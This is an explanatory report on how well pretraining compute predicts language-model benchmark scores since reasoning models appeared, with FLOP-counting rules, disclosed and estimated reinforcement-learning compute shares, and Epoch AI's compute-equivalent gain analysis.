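# Pretraining compute as a predictor of benchmark scores after reasoning models

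## Training stages, inference and how their compute is counted

Pretraining compute is the amount of arithmetic used in the first and usually largest step of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For several years, pretraining compute predicted fairly well how a model would score on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. It became a less reliable predictor from late 2024, when OpenAI, and later its rivals, began releasing reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These models scored far higher in mathematics, coding and science with little added pretraining.

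How well pretraining compute still predicts benchmark scores depends partly on how compute is counted. A current model uses compute in several kinds of training and then, in varying amounts, each time it answers a question. All of this compute can affect its score.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Before pretraining starts, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty for bad predictions, and training reduces it.

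Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Mid-training then continued next-token prediction on 100 billion more carefully chosen tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to learn to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text well but has not been trained as an assistant.

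The boundary between pretraining and mid-training is loose. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that mid-training has no agreed definition and traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training by its position and size, as shorter than the stage before it and longer than the stage after it. This definition allows very different amounts of mid-training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 150 billion of mid-training, an extra 2.5%, while SmolLM3, another open model, had 8 trillion and 3.2 trillion, an extra 40%. Estimates of SmolLM3's pretraining compute could therefore differ by that much depending on whether they include mid-training.

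The content of mid-training probably matters more than its size. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in their mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. A base model's score may therefore partly reflect reasoning data, though the effect of such data is usually attributed to later training.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to example questions. The prediction task is the same as in pretraining, but with far less text. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

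Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently, because the model writes the answers itself and an automatic check decides which of them earn reward. A mathematics answer has to match the known result; a program has to pass its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek set out the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and had it write 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The procedure then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

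advantage = (this answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Other terms in the formula limit how far a single update can shift the model. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the format reward, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason to expect pretraining to keep mattering.

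DeepSeek ran 10,400 such updates, each on 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

The steps a model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought. Older models could already produce one when given prompts such as "Let's think step by step". But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to continue for longer, and that RL on problems with checkable answers made long chains useful.

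Inference is the process of running a trained model. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next, using roughly the same amount of computation each time. A longer chain of thought therefore uses more computation to answer a question, without changing the model's parameters.

### Two rules for counting FLOP

Almost every compute figure in this field comes from one of two approximations:

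training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

The factors of 2 and 6 both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains that this pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values. That adds about four operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6.

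DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model: it sends each token through only a fraction of its network. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts them at 37 billion and the pretraining text at 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining then cost

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

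and a 10,000-token answer costs

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10,000 = 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP.

The pretraining run used about as much compute as 4.4 billion such answers, so the inference for a benchmark of a few hundred questions is negligible by comparison. A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would use as much compute as the pretraining run in about six weeks.

The rules leave out attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the omitted compute, as a fraction of the counted compute, equals the text length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a width of 7,000, attention adds 12% at 10,000 tokens and doubles the total at 84,000. The inference rule is adequate for ordinary answers but too low for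 the longest chains of thought, by an amount that depends on the model's design. Olmo 3, for instance, restricts attention in three of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

A bigger problem is that many developers do not publish the inputs. Epoch AI then estimates compute from hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in training. The two methods can give different results. For Meta's Llama 3-70B, the estimate is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the token count and 9.8 × 10^24 from the hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for the first GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a roughly fivefold range.

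### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows over many orders of magnitude. With model size and data in the right balance, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%.

Benchmark scores cannot behave like that for long, because they have a floor and a ceiling. Blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25%. At the top, some questions have wrong official answers, so even a perfect model falls short of 100%. Between the two, the score depends on how hard the questions are. Imagine that each question has some amount of compute above which models usually get it right. If a few questions need very little, a few need a great deal, and most lie somewhere in the middle on a logarithmic scale, the running total climbs slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The usual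 formula for such a curve is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where C is compute, m is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale and k sets the steepness. Take a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, and a k at which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four. Successive tenfold steps around the midpoint then give scores of about 29, 39, 60, 81 and 91%. The same tenfold increase is worth 10 points at either end and 21 in the middle.

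Published results show benchmark scores flattening at both low and high compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored barely above chance, and that scores rose by about 12 points with each tenfold increase beyond that. Ettinger and colleagues studied open models trained with between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP. Small models scored at chance on some tests, while on others scores levelled off as the error rate approached the rate of labelling errors. For small models, they instead used a measure based on the probability a model assigns to the correct text, which can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence that extra compute had no effect.

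### What it means to predict a score

Compute is a good predictor of a benchmark score if knowing the compute leaves only a narrow range of likely scores. That is a separate matter from how steeply scores rise. A trend line can climb steadily while individual models lie far above and below it, and then it says little about any one of them. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results, all from models that predate the reasoning models, give a feel for the scatter:

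| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

The first four models differ in compute by at most a factor of 2.6, but their scores span 13 points, about what the trend line gives for a tenfold increase in compute. Their order by score is also almost the reverse of their order by compute. Measurement noise explains some of this, but not all, since the standard errors are only about 2 to 4 points. GPT-4 had roughly twenty times the compute of DeepSeek-V2, which came out a year later, and scored 9 points lower. Compute was therefore only ever a rough predictor on this test. It separated very small models from very large ones but was close to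 useless for ranking models with similar compute. This scatter existed before reasoning models, so any claim that they broke the relationship has to take it into account.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard even for people with doctorates in the subject. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch results, reports 96.0% for that model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five rivals, so the test no longer separates the leading models. Scoring rules can now affect a score more than the choice of model does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 93% to below 60% when the testers counted its safety refusals as failures. MMLU is an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options per question instead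 of four. DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro in December 2024.

MATH Level 5 is the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* described MATH as too easy to tell the best models apart, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think has since scored 96.2% across its levels. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-problem contest for strong US school students in which every answer is a whole number. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on the 2025 problems, compared with 0.9% for Olmo 2 Instruct, its predecessor of the same size. OTIS Mock AIME uses practice papers in the same format from a US olympiad training programme. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra no longer include any of these mathematics tests or MMLU-Pro.

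FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original problems that take a specialist hours or days each, 43 of them in the top tier, Tier 4. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Such errors can limit the highest possible score without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's tests give a model a token budget of one million tokens per problem. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, up from 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, according to The Next Web (2026). That is 40 of 41 problems, because the two public ones are not counted. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%, according to The Decoder.

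Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from across the academic disciplines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports the highest score for Claude Fable 5.2 itself, at 74.2%, and gives GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. Both models could use tools such as web search. Tools alone add several points on this test. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without them and 64.7% with them, according to the summary *Humanity's Last Exam*.

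### The arrival of o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On AIME, o1 scored several times as high as GPT-4o, the company's leading general model at the time. OpenAI also published two charts, with compute on logarithmic scales, showing that AIME accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on RL and with the compute spent while answering. ARC Prize, which runs a rival benchmark, interpreted o1 as a full extension of step-by-step prompting, with chains of thought used in training as well as in answering. The profile *o1* (2024) reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on the day of the announcement that o1 worked on a question for seconds and that the company wanted later versions to work for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially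 from those on pretraining, but gave no FLOP figure for either.

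## How much compute post-training uses

Reasoning models are usually said to have made large gains from little added training. Outsiders cannot check this for o1 because OpenAI gave no FLOP figure for it. DeepSeek published enough about R1, which scored about as well as o1, to test the claim on that model. For most other models, only partial disclosures and outside estimates are available. Below, "disclosed" figures come from the developer, and "estimated" figures are inferred.

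### Counting the FLOP in reinforcement learning

Both of the earlier counting rules apply to RL, the inference rule while the model writes an answer and the training rule while it learns from it. With N for the number of active parameters,

RL FLOP ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If every answer goes into training, each token takes 8N FLOPs. But developers often discard some answers after they have already used 2N per token to generate them. For its December 2025 model, DeepSeek left out of the updates any below-average answer that the model had since become much less likely to write, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). If a developer drops half of all tokens before the update, each remaining token takes 10N, and if it drops nine-tenths, each takes 26N.

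Other models may run alongside the one being trained. DeepSeek's procedure for R1 also passed each answer through a frozen reference copy to limit how far training could drift, which adds roughly another 2N. Grading can also use compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that follows the EU's rules for counting training compute, includes in its count 32 extra GPUs that ran a grading model throughout each RL stage.

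Developers disclose GPU-hours more often than FLOP, but the number of FLOP per GPU-hour varies. *Thomson* estimates GPU utilisation at 85% in continued pretraining but at 35% and 56% in its two RL stages, with wide margins of error on both RL figures. A GPU-hour of RL therefore tends to perform fewer operations than a GPU-hour of pretraining.

### Working out DeepSeek-R1's share

DeepSeek disclosed R1's GPU-hours in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), and those of the underlying model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek trained both on Nvidia H800 chips. R1-Zero is the version DeepSeek trained by RL alone, in the 10,400-update run described earlier.

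| Stage | H800 GPU-hours (disclosed) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 GPU-hours, equal to 5.5% of pretraining compute and 5.0% of the table's total. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the reasoning training cost $294,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining. R1 used about 30 times as much post-training compute as the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3, which needed only 5,000 GPU-hours.

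These figures came out months after the model. Until then, the standard estimate came from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which assumed 8,000 updates, 1,024 questions per update, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens in total. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly 20% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek project and called them the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. They were far too high. DeepSeek used 32 questions per update and 16 answers per question, which makes 512 answers per update rather than 65,536.

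Based on the disclosed numbers, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training. If they averaged between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, the run used an estimated 6 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 to 0.5% of pretraining compute. But it took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so each GPU-hour of RL did between a twentieth and an eighth as much arithmetic. Epoch AI had estimated that pretraining ran at about 23% of the chips' peak speed and thought 5% was unrealistically low for RL, but the disclosed figures imply 1 to 3% for RL. Part of the reason is probably that the chips must wait for the longest answers to finish. DeepSeek also moved models in and out of GPU memory between generating answers, scoring them and updating the model.

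The premise therefore holds for R1. Reasoning training added about 5% to the cost of GPU time and probably well under 1% to the FLOP, though these figures exclude DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

### How the share grew

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The GPU hours disclosed for DeepSeek-V3 give a ratio above 500.

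For some early reasoning models, RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it developed from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. In a May 2025 analysis, Epoch AI converted this to roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.4% of the original model's pretraining compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 RL updates, each using 8 answers to each of 64 problems. At about 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 460 million tokens and an estimated compute of less than 0.01% of pretraining.

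Those two percentages understate the compute behind the models. Both models had first trained on worked reasoning from other models, DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's, and the totals leave out the compute behind those examples. DeepSeek's base model also had some help of this kind, since DeepSeek found that the web pages it trained on included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer who trains on a stronger model's outputs can reach high scores with very little RL. The models that set new records therefore matter most for the premise, but the disclosures about them are poorer.

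OpenAI's o3 is one of them. A chart in OpenAI's announcement showed o3 with ten times the training compute of o1 (disclosed), although o3 came out four months later. The presenters didn't specify what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which a model with so little total training could hardly have done.

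In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that a tenfold increase from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

xAI came closest to doing so in public. It disclosed that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, a figure reported by Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* repeats the company's description of RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The same account has a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency, which a raw FLOP count would miss. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025)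 read the launch as meaning equal compute for pretraining and RL. That may be right, but "scale" could refer to the number of GPUs or to GPU-hours, and with R1's kind of utilisation equal hours would be a long way from equal FLOP.

DeepSeek scaled up post-training more slowly. It disclosed that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used compute "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost" and said open models do poorly on hard tasks partly because they get too little compute at this stage. If the baseline is the original V3 pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, a little under twice R1's total. As part of post-training, DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search. These models generated training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of RL updates of its own. Before post-training, DeepSeek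 also did next-token training on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as in V3's pretraining. This report classes that as mid-training, and the 10% doesn't include it.

The highest post-training shares in 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and builds its models on other companies' base models. For Composer 1.5, released in February, Cursor used the same base model as for the previous version but did 20 times more RL, and Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presented a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review 2026* gives the compute split in Cursor's chart as 15% for Moonshot's training and 85% for Cursor's own, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) also gives 85%. Cursor's 85% includes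 some continued pretraining, so the RL share is lower by an unknown amount.

| Model | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 0.2% | GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 5.5% | GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 0.4%, RL only | FLOP | Estimated from disclosed hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01%, RL only | FLOP | Estimated |
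| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100%, RL only | Unclear | Estimated from xAI's wording |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Dec 2025) | over 10% | Cost | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 (Feb 2026) | over 100% | Compute | Disclosed, second-hand |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | about 570%, with mid-training | Compute | Disclosed, second-hand |

Cursor's percentages describe a specialist coding model, and a company that gets its base model from someone else can put nearly all its own compute into later stages. They are therefore no guide to what a leading general model uses. They do show that a developer can now use several times as much compute after pretraining as during it, and for such a model, pretraining compute alone leaves out most of the training.

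### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

Epoch AI's argument starts from the 100-to-1 ratio of pretraining to post-training. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it adds almost nothing to the cost, and Epoch AI judges that with the new reasoning methods this was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. It also estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its hypothetical example, a model has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of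 post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These figures aren't estimates of OpenAI's actual spending. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million.

That explains why a smaller run could be good enough, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 to get a better model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. RL takes many trial runs, each slower and more expensive on a bigger model, and it needs problems and graders that take months to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of hardware. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have meant about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such a run needs at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025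 for everything, including serving its users.

These arguments make the conclusion plausible, but they are about incentives, and OpenAI has not disclosed total compute for either model. The tenfold saving is even less certain. Epoch AI calls it a rough figure from limited data that varies with the benchmark, and because it comes from benchmark scores, it can't serve as independent evidence of how much compute GPT-5 used. The claim also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. In a 2026 comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three. Ettinger and colleagues give a small example from Olmo 3, where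 post-training lasted about nine days and they ran each stage several times to find settings that worked.

The wider pattern, which depends less on GPT-5, is that most record-setting models after GPT-4 improved without a comparable rise in total training compute, as R1 did. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than their smaller rivals.

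### Two predictions from 2025

Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that RL would not use so little compute for long. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch made the prediction.

The date when the gap closes depends on the starting point, and the R1 estimate used for it proved too high. Starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP in January 2025, when the largest runs used about 10^26, growth of tenfold every four months closes the gap around the end of 2025. Starting from 10^22 FLOP, which fits DeepSeek's later disclosures better, the same growth takes until about September 2026.

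The available evidence suggests that RL compute did catch up with pretraining compute at some companies. xAI said it had for Grok 4, before either date, and Cursor's RL compute passed pretraining compute in February 2026, though on a modest base model. DeepSeek's RL compute was still far below its pretraining compute in December 2025. There is little evidence about other developers' leading models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the labs as "laser focused" on increasing RL compute, but this doesn't establish RL's share of the total.

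The predicted slowdown is harder to check, partly because the limit keeps rising. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one site could do more than 20 such runs a month in December 2025, and that another will manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. That is a little over threefold growth a year, far slower than tenfold every four months. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also expects further big increases in RL to become impractical soon, since the earlier ones started from such a low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become more efficient since o3.

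The other prediction, from September 2025, was that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it appears to have come true. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's description would confirm the prediction if "largest" refers to total compute, but it could refer to the number of chips. A rough calculation favours the prediction either way. At 30% utilisation and the speed of an H100, an older chip than the ones OpenAI used, 100,000 GPUs perform 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. Epoch AI's first estimate above 10^26 FLOP was for Grok 3, which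 came out in the same month as GPT-4.5.

None of this evidence shows how much of Astra's compute went to pretraining. OpenAI attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and any split among the three would fit both that description and Epoch AI's prediction. You's expectation in 2025 was that no pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

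## Reasoning models against the trend across many models

If reasoning training raises scores a lot but adds very little compute, reasoning models should lie well above the usual line on a plot of scores against compute. Epoch AI maintains such a plot for two benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond above 10^24 FLOP, as noted earlier, and about 17 points on MATH Level 5, with more scatter. DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than older models with the same training compute, but so do Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, which are not reasoning models. Epoch AI gives all three as examples of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve more with the same compute.

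o1 isn't on the plot at all. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it, or for many of the other top scorers. In the GPQA Diamond results published with the plot, the five highest scores all belong to models without an estimate: o1-preview (70%), o1-mini (61%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (58%) and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58% and 56%). The best model with an estimate is Llama 3.1-405B, at 51%. So the models most likely to break the trend are missing from it, and so are the best ordinary models of the time, which might have changed the trend line itself.

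The slope is also uncertain. The published results include 14 models with compute estimates of at least 10^24 FLOP, all released before o1, and a straight line fitted to them rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's figure of 12 points probably depends on models it added later or on a different way of fitting the line.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI approached the problem differently in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score. The answer, as a multiple of the compute GPT-4o actually used, is o1's compute-equivalent gain. Their method has five steps:

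1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of one developer's ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from compute.
3. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
4. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
5. Divide that compute by the ordinary model's actual training compute.

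With the S-curve formula from earlier, step 4 means solving for compute:

log C* = m + (1/k) × ln[(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − score)]

gain = C* ÷ the ordinary model's compute

Ho and Berg calculated a gain of about 9 for o1 at its highest reasoning setting over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the two share a base model. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. On the 12-point trend, 20% more compute corresponds to about one point.

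Ho and Berg consider this plausibly a bigger advance, on these benchmarks, than the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The comparison is loose because researchers usually measure the gain from a new design by loss. For example, an experiment published by Epoch AI measured how much extra compute a small version of GPT-2 needed to reach the same loss without a given improvement. Reasoning training is meant to produce correct answers rather than better predictions of ordinary text, so its gain can only be defined relative to a benchmark.

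### One example worked with different slopes

According to the profiles *o1* and Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 48%. Ho and Berg found that this 29-point difference was equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute on OpenAI's curve, so the curve must rise by an average of about 30 points per tenfold increase in this range. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's compute. If it was the same as GPT-4's, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, an ordinary model would need 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP to match o1. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used twice that much to train GPT-4.5, which is an ordinary model.

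The 12-point slope gives a very different result:

29 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.4, and 10^2.4 ≈ 260

The matching model would now need about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 14 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Because the slope is in the exponent, a line 2.5 times shallower raises the gain to the power of 2.5 rather than multiplying it by 2.5, so a 9-fold gain becomes about 240-fold.

OpenAI's curve is steeper for several reasons. Each new GPT had better data and training methods as well as more compute, and plotting scores against compute alone attributes all of the improvement to compute. Among models from many developers, recent ones with modest compute often match older and larger ones, which flattens the line. Errors in the compute estimates flatten it further. Scores of 48% and 77% also lie in the steep middle of an S-curve, while the 12-point figure includes the flatter part near chance.

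Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a cleaner comparison, since Meta released all three sizes on the same day and trained them in much the same way. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest scored 25% with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the largest scored 51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of about 17 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, o1's 29 points correspond to about 47 times as much pretraining compute. Given the measurement errors in the two Llama scores alone, that factor could be anywhere from about 25 to 120.

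| Slope taken from | Points per tenfold compute | Gain of o1 over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own models | about 30 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, three sizes | about 17 | about 47 |
| All models above 10^24 FLOP | about 12 | about 260 |

The first row estimates how much more compute OpenAI would have needed if its methods had kept improving as its models grew, as they usually do. The second is closer to the effect of compute alone, which is what most people would take "compute-equivalent" to mean. By that standard, a gain of about 10 is probably too low for GPQA Diamond.

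A very large gain may not correspond to any model that a developer could build. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and lists long reasoning, and the RL that makes it useful, among changes that "are not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A commenter replied that they are quantifiable, because a much smaller model with such training can match a larger one without it. The reply is right if some ordinary model reaches the reasoning model's score, but otherwise the gain depends entirely on how the fitted curve is extended past the data.

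### Benchmarks that gained little

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. Reasoning models scored essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than 5 points higher on most of the others. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark. OpenAI likewise reported little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing. The compute-equivalent gain is 1 where reasoning makes no difference, and would be below 1 if the reasoning model did worse.

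Their main explanation is that some tasks are easier to train on. RL uses automatic checks, which work well for mathematics, and developers have worked hard on mathematics. Fiction is much harder to grade. GeoBench may also depend on how well a model interprets images, and developers have probably put less effort into it.

Both explanations have exceptions. VPCT also relies on images, yet reasoning models do notably better on it. AidanBench requires creative, open-ended answers, but o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5 on it, even though GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model known for its writing and was probably trained with more compute. Ho and Berg think the explanations are broadly right but can't be used to predict the gain on a particular benchmark.

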